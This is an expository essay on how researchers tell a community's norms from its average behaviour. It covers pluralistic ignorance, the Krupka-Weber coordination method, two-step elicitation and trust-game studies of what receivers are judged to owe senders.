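# Identifying a community's norms and combining the standards of communities that disagree

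## What a community norm is and how it differs from average behaviour

A community norm is a standard of conduct that the members of a group hold and expect one another to hold. Examples include keeping promises, returning favours and waiting one's turn. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and anthropologists study such standards, usually under the name "social norms", and psychologists sometimes write "injunctive norms" to stress that they mean what people approve of. These standards are informal, in that no legislature enacts them and people enforce them with praise, gossip or ridicule instead of fines. Norms vary from group to group, so two communities can each have a settled view of what a person owes a stranger and still disagree.

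A descriptive average, unlike a norm, is the mean or another summary of what people actually do. The two are easy to confuse because conduct is easier to count than opinion about conduct, and because they often match. When they differ, the mistake matters to anyone who needs to know the standard itself, such as an anthropologist writing about a village or a company deciding how an AI system should treat users in many countries.

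The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood invented a case in which a community's norm is the opposite of its average behaviour. Gaus (2014) retells it in a review of their book *Explaining Norms*. In the case, all "Moldovans" judge that nobody should urinate in a public swimming pool. Each knows that the others agree, disapproves of the act and feels guilty about it. They all do it anyway, each believing that the others don't. An observer who looked only at their behaviour would conclude that Moldovans see nothing wrong with it, although every one of them would say the opposite if asked.

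Hospital staff are supposed to clean their hands at set moments, but compliance is generally low, according to Sands and Aunger (2020), in *Determinants of hand hygiene compliance among nurses in US hospitals*. They asked 540 American nurses three questions about the rule. The first, whether one should clean one's hands at a given moment, measures a personal normative belief, which is what one person thinks people ought to do. The second, how many nurses out of ten always do it, measures an empirical expectation, which is a belief about what other people will do. The third, whether most other nurses think one should do it, measures a normative expectation, which is a belief about what other people think ought to be done.

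| Moment | Think one should always do it | Believe most other nurses think one always should | Believe ten nurses out of ten always do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before entering a patient's room | 81.7% | 62.6% | 13.9% |
| On leaving the room | 90.4% | 75.0% | 21.1% |
| After taking vital signs | 75.6% | 50.9% | 14.6% |
| After cleaning a wound | 98.7% | 90.4% | 69.3% |

Most nurses accept the rule, but few expect everyone to follow it. On average, they estimate that just under seven in ten nurses follow it when entering a room. Sands and Aunger surveyed nurses but did not observe their hand hygiene, so the figures cannot show how many break the rule, and respondents have an obvious reason to give the approved answer. Still, the answers show that a person can hold a standard firmly while expecting a fair number of colleagues to fall short of it.

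### Why a pattern of behaviour is not a norm

Some social scientists have nevertheless defined norms by behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986 that a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish them when they do not. This approach is attractive because researchers can observe behaviour without relying on what people say about themselves.

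Tooth brushing is a counterexample to the simplest version, on which any recurrent pattern of behaviour is a norm. Nearly everyone in many countries brushes their teeth every morning, but they would carry on if they learned that their neighbours had stopped, because the habit does not depend on anyone's expectations. The encyclopedia contrasts it with a shared rule of fairness about pay, since nobody would ask for a salary in proportion to their education if they expected employers to pay strictly by seniority. Measuring how common a behaviour is does not distinguish a habit like tooth brushing from a rule like the one about pay.

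Axelrod's punishment clause deals with tooth brushing, but it creates other problems. He and others who define norms this way often use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The only way to punish a defector in this game is to defect in return, so an observer who sees a player defect cannot tell whether she is breaking the norm or enforcing it. People also often follow norms when they are completely anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught, which fear of punishment cannot explain.

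A community can also have a norm that its members rarely follow. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Ik of north-eastern Uganda in the 1960s and described starving people who went to great lengths not to share. They hunted alone, so that no one would be present to claim a portion, and they avoided being given things. This evasion is evidence that the Ik had a norm of reciprocity, though on a behavioural view they had none. Hunting alone to avoid sharing makes sense only for someone who accepts, or knows that his neighbours accept, that a companion would have a claim on the meat.

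Turnbull concluded instead that the Ik had a culture of selfishness, and his book made them notorious for it. Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, reject that conclusion. They accept that Turnbull may have seen what he described, but he saw it during a severe famine, and people shared again once they had something to share. The Ik have an adage, *tomora maráŋ*, meaning "it is good to share", and 46 of the 60 people asked said that earth spirits make trouble for those who do not. The researchers also gave 120 adults 2,000 shillings each, about a day's wage, and let them pass any part of it to an anonymous member of the community. Players who heard nothing about need or spirits gave about as much as people elsewhere in the world, and players who heard about both gave significantly more. Across all versions, the mean gift was 30 per cent but the most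 common gift was nothing, so a summary of behaviour could hide the norm expressed in the adage, depending on which of these figures it used. Townsend did this work between 2016 and 2018, so it cannot settle what the Ik believed fifty years earlier, but it is consistent with the view that Turnbull's lone hunters were avoiding an obligation they recognised.

Some current views still resemble the behavioural view. Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews suggested in 2022 that some norms may not be represented in anyone's mind and may emerge just from repeated interaction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). That could be right for norms such as how close people stand when they talk. It explains norms about promises or debts less well, because people can usually say what they think is owed and complain when they do not get it.

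### Expectations and accountability

Because behaviour alone is not enough to identify a norm, some accounts look at what people believe about one another. The most influential is the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's. As Lawless quotes her in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, a social norm is a rule that individuals prefer to follow if they believe that most people in their reference network follow it and think they ought to follow it. The reference network is the set of people whose conduct and opinions matter to the person choosing. A norm exists only if enough people have this conditional preference. There is no fixed number that counts as enough, and people may differ in how many others must follow the rule before they will.

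In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) predicts that people will usually act on what they think others approve of, even when it conflicts with their personal normative beliefs, which are their own views about what should be done. For example, a new mother in Sierra Leone who has learned that colostrum, the first milk after birth, is good for a baby is still likely to withhold it if her mother-in-law and the older women of the village disagree. Bicchieri points to a body of social psychology research in which personal beliefs, even about honesty, often fail to correlate with behaviour, while beliefs about what one's group approves of regularly do.

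The conditions also distinguish norms from conventions and moral rules. To follow a convention, such as using a particular sign language, a person needs only the empirical expectation that others follow it, because she already wants to be understood. A moral rule, as Bicchieri uses the term, is one that people follow regardless of what others do. To tell moral rules from norms, she asks whether other people's violations excuse one's own. "Nobody else pays" is a tolerable reason for not paying one's dues, but the fact that others are joining in an atrocity is no reason to join them.

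A norm usually requires behaviour that is not in a person's immediate interest. Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show the effect of a norm. The table ranks the four outcomes for one of the two players.

| Outcome | Without a norm | With a norm of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Second best | Best |
| She defects, the other cooperates | Best | Third |
| She cooperates, the other defects | Worst | Worst |
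| Both defect | Third | Second best |

Without a norm, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and both end up with their third choice. With the norm, a player who defects on a cooperator loses more than she gains, either because she is punished or because she feels the other player was entitled to better. She now does best to cooperate if the other player cooperates, but still does best to defect if the other defects. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which everybody follows the norm and one in which nobody does, so a community can know what its members should do and still be stuck in the second.

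Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood define norms differently. On their definition, a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members have attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know this. The attitudes can be judgements, expectations or dispositions to blame. A norm can exist even if nobody complies with it, which is why the Moldovans count as having one. On this account, the function of norms is to make people accountable to one another by giving others a recognised right to demand something and to object when it isn't done. Gaus doubts that the definition captures this accountability. He says he disapproves of eating sushi but does not hold those who eat it to account.

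The Moldovan case is harder for Bicchieri to explain. The Moldovans believe that others comply and that others think they should, so her conditions are met. Yet they do not comply, and it is a strain to say that they prefer to. Gaus concedes that her model may miss such cases but considers this a minor drawback. He would judge a model by what it explains and predicts, not by whether it fits every use of the English word "norm", and he thinks experiments have supported hers. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann object to both accounts in *What Are Social Norms?* (2024). They argue that attitudes alone do not create a norm, and that one comes into being when enough members communicate to enough others that they want something to be obligatory, if only by tutting at people who stand on the wrong side of an escalator.

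For most ordinary norms, it makes little difference which account is right, because people hold the standard, know that others hold it, and have let one another know. The accounts differ when a group's members are mistaken about which standards the others hold.

### When a group is wrong about its own opinions

Pluralistic ignorance is a situation in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on social norms illustrates it with landlords interviewed by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and described in a 1972 work. Every one of them said that he or she would rent to an unmarried couple. Asked about other landlords, they estimated that only half would. If the interviewed landlords were typical and candid, the true figure was close to 100 per cent, and each had taken a view that nearly all shared for one that divided the trade. (Candour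 is a real "if" here, since it costs nothing to tell an interviewer that one is broad-minded.)

Bicchieri explains how such a mistake can keep a norm alive that hardly anyone likes. People look to others for clues about what is proper. They see others conforming, and nobody says what they think because dissent is embarrassing or dangerous. Each person knows that she conforms only under pressure, but takes her neighbours' conduct as a sign of what they believe. She concludes that she is the exception and keeps quiet, so to her neighbours she looks like another supporter. Publishing the true state of opinion may not be enough to end this. People have to believe both the figures and that others will act on them, because whoever stops conforming first may still be punished.

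Bicchieri counts such a rule as a norm because people hold the expectations that sustain it, even though those expectations are false. Brennan and his co-authors do not, because the supporting attitudes are missing and so nobody can know of them. A researcher who asks people what they think may therefore identify different norms from one who asks them what others think. The nurses show a mild form of this problem. Four in five said that one should always clean one's hands before entering a room, but more than a third did not think that most of their colleagues agreed. This falls short of pluralistic ignorance because the majority judged their colleagues' views correctly.

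### A game in which standard and conduct share a scale

Hand washing and pool manners are hard to compare across societies, so researchers have relied heavily on the trust game, which expresses an obligation as a sum of money. The two players, a sender and a receiver, are usually anonymous to each other. The sender starts with some money, say 10 units, and may pass any part of it to the receiver. The experimenter multiplies the amount passed, by three in the standard version. The receiver then decides how much to return, if any.

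If the sender passes on all 10 units, the receiver gets 30. If he returns 15, each ends with 15 (assuming he started with nothing). If he returns 10, the sender has the 10 she began with and he keeps 20. If he returns nothing, he has 30 and she has nothing. A purely selfish receiver keeps everything, and a sender who foresees this passes on nothing, so the pair have 10 units between them when they could have had 30.

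Suppose that of ten receivers, each holding 30, five return 15 and five return nothing. The average return is 7.5, an amount that none of them returned and that would leave a sender with less than she started with. All ten, including the five who kept everything, might say that a receiver ought to return 15. Ten receivers in another country might return the same average but say that 10 is enough.

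This raises two questions. The first is how to find the figure a community regards as owed, given that conduct can be misleading evidence and people may misreport their own opinions or misjudge their neighbours'. The second is how to set a single rule for two communities when one regards 15 as owed and the other 10. This is separate from whether either norm has any moral authority.

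## Experiments that elicit norms from people's judgements

People's conduct can be a misleading guide to their norms, and people may misreport their own opinions, so some researchers instead pay participants to predict their group's opinion. The best-known way of doing this is the coordination method, which the economists Krupka and Weber proposed in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). *Incentivizing social norm elicitation* (Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo, 2026) describes it as arguably the most popular measure of norms in economics today.

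### The coordination method step by step

A participant reads about a person, "Individual A", who has to choose among several actions. In the practice example, A notices a wallet left in a coffee shop and can take it, leave it alone, ask the people nearby or hand it to the manager. The participant rates how socially acceptable each action is, choosing from "very inappropriate", "somewhat inappropriate", "somewhat appropriate" and "very appropriate". At the end, the experimenter draws one action at random, and everyone who gave it the most common rating in the session earns a bonus, which was $5 or $10 in the original study.

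Participants earn the bonus by guessing what the others will answer, knowing that the others are guessing too, and earn nothing for stating their own opinion. Any answer can win if the others also choose it, so participants need a shared idea of which answer to expect. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people in this position settle on a focal point, an answer that stands out to all of them because of their common culture. Krupka and Weber assume that when the question is about appropriateness, the focal point is the group's norm. They left a neutral rating off the scale because the midpoint might have stood out for reasons unrelated to any norm.

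The experimenters score the four ratings −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, then average the scores for each action. A norm in this sense is the set of average scores for all the actions a person could take, so it can show that arriving five minutes late is worse at a funeral than at a bar.

Krupka and Weber tried the method on the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the other player has no say. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other player with nothing, and the dictator can give away any number of dollars. In their "bully" version, both start with $5, and the dictator can give up to $5 or take up to $5. The eleven outcomes are the same in both games, but a dictator who wants to end with $8 gives $2 in the standard game and takes $3 in the bully game. Each of the 199 raters, recruited at three American universities, saw only one version.

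| Dictator ends with | Other player ends with | Average rating, standard game | Average rating, bully game |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 | $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 | $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 | $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 | $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 | $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $0 | $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Raters judged an equal split to be the most appropriate choice in both games. They judged unequal outcomes more harshly when the dictator had to take money to reach them. They rated ending with $6 as mildly appropriate if the dictator had given $4, but mildly inappropriate if the dictator had taken $1. The norm therefore concerns both the dictator's action and the final split.

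### From ratings to behaviour

To predict conduct from these ratings, Krupka and Weber assume that people care about money and about acting appropriately. The utility of an action *a*, meaning how attractive it is to the person choosing, is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money the action brings her, V is the value she puts on that money, N(a) is the action's average appropriateness rating, and γ is the weight she gives to the norm. A person whose γ is zero always takes the most money. To estimate the weights, Krupka and Weber simplify the value of money to a constant, β, times the number of dollars.

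They then had 106 other students play the dictator, about half in each game. Each dictator went alone into a hallway, moved dollar bills between two envelopes and dropped the other player's envelope into a box, so that nobody could tell who had given what. The weights that best fitted these choices were β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858.

Suppose a dictator with these weights must choose between keeping everything and splitting equally. In the standard game, keeping everything is worth 0.656 × 10 − 1.858 × 0.80, or 5.07, and an equal split is worth 0.656 × 5 + 1.858 × 0.87, or 4.90, so she keeps everything. In the bully game, the same calculation gives 4.89 and 5.01, so she splits equally. Her choice changes only because the ratings differ, since the payoffs are the same in both games.

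Real dictators do not all choose alike, so the model converts utilities into probabilities. The probability of choosing action a is e^u(a) divided by the sum of that quantity over all eleven actions. The next table compares the percentages calculated from the published weights and ratings with the students' actual choices.

| Amount left to the other player | Standard game, model | Standard game, actual | Bully game, model | Bully game, actual |
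|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23% | 31% | 24% | 30% |
| $1 to $4 | 48% | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| $5 | 19% | 15% | 27% | 33% |
| More than $5 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 9% |

The model correctly predicts that equal splits become more common in the bully game and small gifts become rarer, but it understates the size of the shift. Krupka and Weber also fitted the weights to these same choices, which made the choices easier to predict. The ratings, however, came from people other than those who made the choices, and without the ratings the model would predict no difference between the games.

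A harder test is to apply the weights from the hallway experiment to games that other researchers had already run. In one, the dictator could walk away with $10 and the other player would never learn there had been a game. Average sharing fell by about half when dictators had this option. Raters scored walking away at −0.07 and keeping everything in the standard game at −0.80, although the money is the same. In another, dictators divided $5, and some could also take $1 from the other player. Equal splits were much rarer among dictators who could take. The score for giving nothing rose from −0.75 to −0.26 when taking was possible, presumably because the dictator could then have done something worse. The weights correctly predicted the main changes in both games, but they predicted too much fairness when the stake was $5.

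The weights also give the amount of money a person would give up to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate, which is the ratio 2γ/β. It was $5.66 in the hallway experiment, $5.68 in the game with the exit and $2.67 in the game with a $5 stake. Each amount is slightly more than half the stake, so people may value the norm in proportion to the sum in play rather than at a fixed amount. If so, an amount measured in one game cannot be applied directly to another with larger stakes.

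### Asking for people's own opinions first

In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) also used a dictator game, but they asked participants what they themselves thought was right, which experimenters using the coordination method don't do. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure's two steps in *Experimental methods*, a review of ways to measure norms. Participants first say whether they believe the dictator should split the money roughly equally, which gives their personal normative beliefs. They then guess how many of the others said yes, which gives their normative expectations. Participants can earn money only for the guess, because experimenters can't check whether someone has reported her own opinion correctly.

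The extra step can reveal pluralistic ignorance, such as that of the landlords who underestimated one another's willingness to rent to unmarried couples. The two-step method would have recorded both the landlords' own willingness and their low estimates of other landlords' willingness. The coordination method would have recorded only those estimates, so a researcher could not have told whether the landlords disagreed or only thought they did.

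In *Variations in the Two-Step Norm Elicitation Procedure*, Plaß found a milder mistake of this kind. British participants divided £2.50 online and rated how appropriate it was to give the other player a fair share (40 or 50 per cent). On average, they thought other people would find it less appropriate than they did themselves. Paying them for correct guesses made them significantly better at identifying the majority's view. Asking these questions before rather than after they divided the money made no significant difference to their giving.

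The two-step method has its own weaknesses. A yes-or-no question about one action is coarse and may miss a second action that people would also accept. Charness and colleagues add that the wording can affect the answer, because people may think of one rule when asked what is "fair" and another when asked what someone "should" do. The method can also appear to find a norm where none exists, if participants who regard every option as neutral still have to name one. People may also give the respectable answer in the unpaid step, though one set of experiments that the review cites found only a small and statistically insignificant effect of this bias.

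Some of these problems are easy to fix. Charness and colleagues report that the two methods gave consistent results when one team replaced the yes-or-no question with the four-point scale. In another comparison, ratings from the coordination method predicted behaviour better. The first step is still needed to find cases in which private opinion differs from perceived opinion.

### Payment, wording and self-interest

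The coordination method is distinctive in paying people to match one another's answers, but the payment often makes little difference to what they answer. In *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025) repeated the standard and bully games with 751 Americans online. Some participants used the coordination method, some guessed the ratings of a separate group, and that group gave its own judgements. The first two tasks each had a paid and an unpaid version. Every version reproduced the original finding that people rate taking as less appropriate than giving, and payment had no significant effect on the ratings.

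The choice of method mattered more. For outcomes that favoured the dictator, ratings in the bully game were 0.22 points lower than in the standard game when people used the paid coordination method, and 0.43 points lower when they gave their own judgements. These direct judgements also fitted the choices of Krupka and Weber's dictators best, though only by a small margin. They were not purely personal, because the question defined "appropriate" as what most people agree is right. Huffman and colleagues suspect that guessing at other people's guesses makes participants unsure, so they respond less to the difference between the games. If they are right, the coordination method tends to understate how much two norms differ.

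König-Kersting (2025), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, tested whether ratings are affected by a contradiction in the original instructions, which ask participants for their own view and then pay them for matching everyone else's. He divided 1,228 American online workers among six versions. Some versions either reminded people of the payment at every rating or mentioned it only in the instructions, one removed the contradiction, and two dropped payment altogether. The average ratings hardly differed between versions. But they varied unusually little between actions, ranging from −0.10 to 0.56, compared with −0.80 to 0.87 in the original study. He suspects this was because he showed the actions one at a time in random order. Careless answering would also narrow the range, and it would make ratings similar across versions whatever the instructions said.

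Many participants do not understand the task. In the study by Huffman and colleagues, almost half of those using the coordination method failed a question about it on the first attempt, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who gave their own judgements. Only 52 per cent of participants in König-Kersting's first experiment could say afterwards whose opinion they were supposed to report. He then required people to answer such questions correctly before they started, which raised the figure to 69 per cent without changing the ratings.

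The confusion may seem harmless only because most people think that splitting money equally is right and also know that others think so. A participant who mistakenly gives her own opinion will therefore usually give the same rating as one who follows the instructions. König-Kersting makes this point and warns against concluding that comprehension does not matter. On a subject where private views and perceived norms differ, the same mistake would mix the two in the ratings.

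Fallucchi and colleagues therefore looked for situations where payment ought to matter, in three studies with a total of 5,114 participants. In one study, 2,512 people typed out strings of characters and learned whether they had done better or worse than another participant. Before anyone received a bonus for this work, they rated how appropriate it would be to give it to whoever had done better. People who stood to lose the bonus had a motive to report that the group disapproved of this rule.

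| Average rating of the rule | People who had done better | People who had done worse |
|---|---|---|
| No payment for matching | 0.705 | 0.626 |
| £1 for matching | 0.667 | 0.674 |

Without payment, the losers rated the rule lower than the winners did, by a small but statistically significant amount. The difference disappeared with payment, which also raised the share of participants who understood the task from 61 to 72 per cent. In another of the studies, which tested for a different bias, male participants rated sexist behaviour about the same whether they saw a photograph of a female or a male researcher, even without payment.

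The effect of payment on self-serving answers may explain an earlier result. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) compared people who had just played the dictator game with people who had only read about it. The 114 students in Maastricht were split equally into dictators, recipients and spectators, and they earned €10 if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched that of another member of their group. Dictators were no more lenient towards selfishness than the others. They scored keeping everything at −0.86, compared with −0.84 among recipients and −0.81 among spectators, and none of the comparisons between the groups was statistically significant. With 38 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a bias as small as the one Fallucchi and colleagues found, but it rules out a large one.

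Erkut and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval, in which people said what they thought was fair before and after playing. Those who had acted less fairly than their stated standard later changed it to match what they had done. People seem more willing to revise their own opinion of what is right than their paid guess about what others think, which is a reason to prefer paid guesses when participants have behaved in ways they may want to excuse.

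### Do people coordinate on the norm or on something else?

Paying participants to match each other's answers rewards any answer that others also give. Participants might therefore rate an action as appropriate because it is common, or pick whichever rating stands out, without thinking about what anyone ought to do.

Raters do not seem to have been reporting what people commonly do. In Krupka and Weber's standard game, 83 per cent of raters called an equal split very appropriate, but only 15 per cent of dictators chose one. About twice as many dictators gave nothing, which 82 per cent of raters called very inappropriate. If raters had been guessing what dictators do, nearly all of them would have had to believe that dictators split the money equally.

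People's ratings vary from action to action and change when giving becomes taking, so people are not simply settling on an eye-catching rating. If matching were all that mattered, they could all tick "very appropriate" every time and always win. Other cues could still have some influence, so several experiments have planted rival focal points. Fallucchi and colleagues had 1,105 people rate a doctor who ignores a beggar, in a story that mentioned the doctor had read an article calling this "very socially appropriate". If money made people seize on any available cue, paid participants should have rated the doctor higher than unpaid ones. The averages were 0.288 and 0.279, a difference well within chance.

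Two of the same economists had earlier attached cues, such as smiling and frowning faces, to the ratings. According to Charness and colleagues, the faces did not distort answers about actions with a clear norm. For actions without one, the faces distorted answers somewhat in a first study but not in a second. Other researchers have used more natural cues, such as a well-known law or information about what other people do, and found no distortion. The risk is probably greatest where the norm is weak, since participants then have little besides the cue to coordinate on.

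*Do Injunctive or Descriptive Social Norms Elicited Using Coordination Games Better Explain Social Preferences?* (Schmidt, 2019) also provides direct evidence that people can answer questions about propriety and prevalence differently. In the study, 328 students in Heidelberg and Frankfurt played ten small dictator games. In each, the dictator chose between two divisions, such as €7 for herself and €4 for the other player, or €5 each. Dictators and recipients then tried to match one another's answers to a question about the first option. About half were asked how appropriate it was, and the rest were asked how many dictators would choose it.

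Answers about how common the option was predicted choices much better than answers about how appropriate it was. A dictator who rated the option one point more common on the scale from −1 to 1 was 37 to 40 percentage points more likely to have chosen it, compared with 14 to 17 points for appropriateness. Across the ten games, average ratings of commonness also closely followed what dictators did, while average ratings of appropriateness followed it only loosely.

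This may be partly because the dictators' choices influenced their beliefs, since they had already chosen and people tend to assume that others are like them. Bicchieri and Xiao avoided that problem by changing what dictators expected before they chose. When dictators' beliefs about what others did conflicted with their beliefs about what others approved of, their beliefs about what others did predicted their giving. Beliefs about approval had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for beliefs about behaviour.

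These results matter to anyone who wants to change behaviour, but they do not count against appropriateness ratings as a measure of the norm. A community can hold a standard that its members often break, and an accurate measure of that standard will then predict their behaviour poorly. If appropriateness ratings had matched the choices as closely as commonness ratings did, researchers could reasonably suspect that the two questions were measuring the same thing. Researchers should therefore not choose between measures of a norm only by how well they predict behaviour.

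### Content, strength and consensus

These experiments are most informative about a norm's content. Because participants rate every option, the researcher learns which act they think best and how much worse they consider each alternative. The ratings of the alternatives mattered more in the dictator games, where participants rated an equal split best in every version and behaviour changed because the alternatives had become more or less respectable.

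A norm's strength can mean how severely a group condemns a breach or how much its members will pay to avoid one. The ratings measure severity only roughly, because averaging them assumes that the step from "very" to "somewhat" inappropriate is as large as the step from "somewhat" inappropriate to "somewhat" appropriate, which nobody has established. Measuring how much people will pay requires data on their choices as well as the ratings, and the $5 games show that the amount varies with the stake.

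Consensus is harder to measure, partly because an average rating doesn't show how much raters agree. In the standard game, most raters called it "somewhat appropriate" for a dictator to keep $6, and only a tenth chose either extreme. They disagreed far more about giving away all $10, which 43 per cent called "very appropriate" and 26 per cent "very inappropriate". Yet the average scores are similar, at 0.14 for keeping $6 and 0.18 for giving everything away, so a researcher needs the full distribution to tell agreement from disagreement.

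Even the distribution can make a group look more united than it is. If 60 per cent of people in a town approve of something, 40 per cent disapprove, and everyone knows this, then under the coordination method everyone does best by reporting approval, even those who disapprove. The result looks unanimous. The first step of the two-step method would show the split if people answered honestly.

Charness and colleagues describe newer methods that try to measure disagreement directly. In one, participants spread 100 tokens over the four ratings instead of picking one, which lets them show uncertainty. In another, the Norm-Drawing Task, they draw a separate profile of ratings for each norm they think exists in a group and estimate how many out of 100 group members would endorse it. Participants reported four or five different normative views on average, even for the dictator game, which researchers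 had usually treated as having one clear norm.

Participants' answers also depend on which group they have in mind. In studies that Charness and colleagues review, American Republicans and Democrats drew on their own party's shared views in the coordination task only when the experiment reminded them of their party. A researcher who wants a particular community's norm therefore has to make clear to participants whose ratings to match.

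## The trust game: what people return and what they are judged to owe

Appropriateness ratings show which actions a group approves of, but they do not directly measure how much one person owes another. Researchers can ask for that amount in the trust game. In *Trust and Cheating*, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2012) asked 428 university students in Rome for their cheating threshold, the smallest amount a sender could get back without feeling cheated. The students also played both roles, so the economists could compare what students demanded as senders with what they returned as receivers.

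Some critics had argued that receivers in a trust game cannot cheat, because they promise nothing. Butler and colleagues compare the game to a taxi ride. Passenger and driver rarely agree on a route beforehand, but the passenger may still feel cheated if the driver takes a needlessly long one.

### Payoffs that separate two standards

Each sender started with €10.50 and could pass on any whole number of euros up to ten. Each receiver started with nothing. Butler and colleagues multiplied the amount passed on by a factor that shrank as the amount grew, instead of tripling it. A receiver got €8.05 if the sender sent €1 and €25.30 if the sender sent €10. The formula is roughly 8√S, where S is the amount sent, so each extra euro adds less than the one before.

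They chose this formula to distinguish two standards that a sender might apply. The break-even standard is that the receiver should return at least what she sent, and the equal-split standard is that he should return half of what he received. If she sends €1 in a tripling game, the two standards require €1 and €1.50, and since people like to answer in whole euros, their answers would hardly show which standard they applied. With the Rome payoffs, the standards require €1 and about €4.03.

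| Sender sends | Receiver gets | Break-even return | Equal-split return | Equal-split return if the amount tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | €8.05 | €1 | €4.03 | €1.50 |
| €4 | €16.05 | €4 | €8.03 | €6.00 |
| €7 | €21.20 | €7 | €10.60 | €10.50 |
| €10 | €25.30 | €10 | €12.65 | €15.00 |

The concave formula separates the standards better than tripling would for amounts up to about €7. Above that, tripling would work better, so answers about small amounts are the most informative in this study.

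An equal split of the receiver's money does not make the two players equally rich. A sender who sends €1 and gets €4.03 back ends with about €13.50, while the receiver keeps about €4. The receiver would have less even if he returned nothing, because he received only €8.05 and the sender kept €9.50. Someone who demands half ignores the money the sender kept. The three economists suggest on the LSE's business blog that an equal split preserves the sender's initial advantage.

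### What senders said they needed back

The students made all their decisions online before they knew which role they would have. They first chose how much to send and then, on ten separate screens, how much to return for each amount they might receive, or did these tasks in the reverse order. They learned that there would be questions about cheating only after making these decisions, so the questions could not influence their play.

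For each amount from €1 to €10, they stated the minimum they would need back "in order to not feel cheated". They then estimated other people's minimums and earned money for accurate estimates, much as in the two-step method of Bicchieri and Xiao.

The first 122 students could leave the threshold question blank, but the experimenters worried that they might feel obliged to answer it. They therefore gave the other 306 students two more options, "this has nothing to do with cheating" and "I don't know". Depending on the amount sent, 13 to 20 per cent chose the first of these, and 77 to 85 per cent gave a threshold.

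Most of these thresholds were at least as high as the amount sent. Among students who gave a threshold, 91 per cent would feel cheated if they sent €1 and got back less, and 79 per cent would feel cheated if they sent €10 and got back less. Of all 306 students who had the extra options, including those who gave no threshold, between 67 and 74 per cent gave a threshold and would feel cheated by a loss.

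The share of students who wanted half of the receiver's money varied between 24 and 34 per cent, counting anyone whose threshold was within the whole euros on either side of an exact half. Students who wanted half when they sent €1 tended to want half at other amounts too, so they seem to have been applying a rule and not just picking a high number.

For €1 sent, the thresholds clustered around €1 and €4, and a statistical test rejected a single peak. Students' estimates of other people's thresholds clustered around the same two points. The clusters merged at larger amounts, where the two standards require more similar returns. An average threshold for €1 would fall between the clusters and describe few of the students, so the choice between a mean, a median and a mode matters here.

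Anyone who demands half would also feel cheated by a loss, because with these payoffs half of the receiver's money is always more than the sender sent. The group therefore largely agrees on a minimum, and a minority thinks the receiver owes considerably more.

Asking students about being "cheated" might have given them the idea. To check this, Butler and colleagues ran the game with 170 other people and asked them to choose descriptions of receivers who returned various amounts. The list included "was generous", "treated me fairly", "was intelligent", "disappointed me" and "cheated me". Returns that fell below more students' thresholds in the main study also drew more negative descriptions, so the original question probably didn't create the thresholds. But the comparison groups disappointment with feeling cheated, and a person can be disappointed by a return without thinking that the receiver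 did anything wrong.

These thresholds do not by themselves establish a community norm. Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2016), in *Trust and Cheating*, the published version of the study, treat them as moral expectations, but they also partly reflect what people claim for themselves. Students whose parents had stressed competitive values, such as striving to be better than others, had higher thresholds, and those whose parents had stressed cooperative values, such as helping others, had lower ones. A high threshold can therefore come from a strict view of what receivers owe or from a wish to come out ahead. Students also attributed similar thresholds to one another, which strengthens the evidence for a shared standard. However, they all attended university in one city, and trust games have produced different results in different countries.

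### Why the average return reveals neither standard

On average, receivers returned 1.28 times what the sender sent. Butler and colleagues calculated this by dividing each student's return by the amount sent, averaging over the ten possible amounts, and then averaging over students. A student who always returned what the sender sent would score 1.00, and one who always returned half of what he received would score 2.01. The second score is so high because, when the sender sent a small amount, half of what the student received was a large multiple of it.

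The average of 1.28 matches neither standard, and very different groups could produce it. If 72 per cent of receivers returned what the sender sent and 28 per cent returned half of what they had, the average would be 1.28 and no sender would lose money. If 64 per cent returned half and 36 per cent returned nothing, the average would be about the same, but more than a third of receivers would violate both standards. An observer who knew only the average could not tell these groups apart, and might conclude in both cases that the norm was to repay the sender with a profit of just over a quarter.

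Butler and colleagues also report that the average proportion of non-cheaters was 0.49. They do not say beside that figure whose threshold they used, but elsewhere they define intentional cheating as returning less than the receiver believes a sender needs in order not to feel cheated. *Cheating in the Trust Game* (Butler, Giuliano and Guiso, 2010), a first version based on the original 122 students, uses the same definition and puts the share of cheaters at 46 per cent. If the 0.49 follows this definition, receivers returned less than they thought senders were owed in about half of their decisions, even though senders would on average have made a profit. The figure could be different if measured against senders' actual thresholds, since receivers may have guessed them wrongly.

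The students expected receivers to return an average of 1.27 times the amount sent, almost exactly what receivers did return. Yet they expected, on average, that only 42 per cent of receivers would return enough to keep them from feeling cheated. They did not lower their idea of what was owed to match these accurate and fairly pessimistic empirical expectations.

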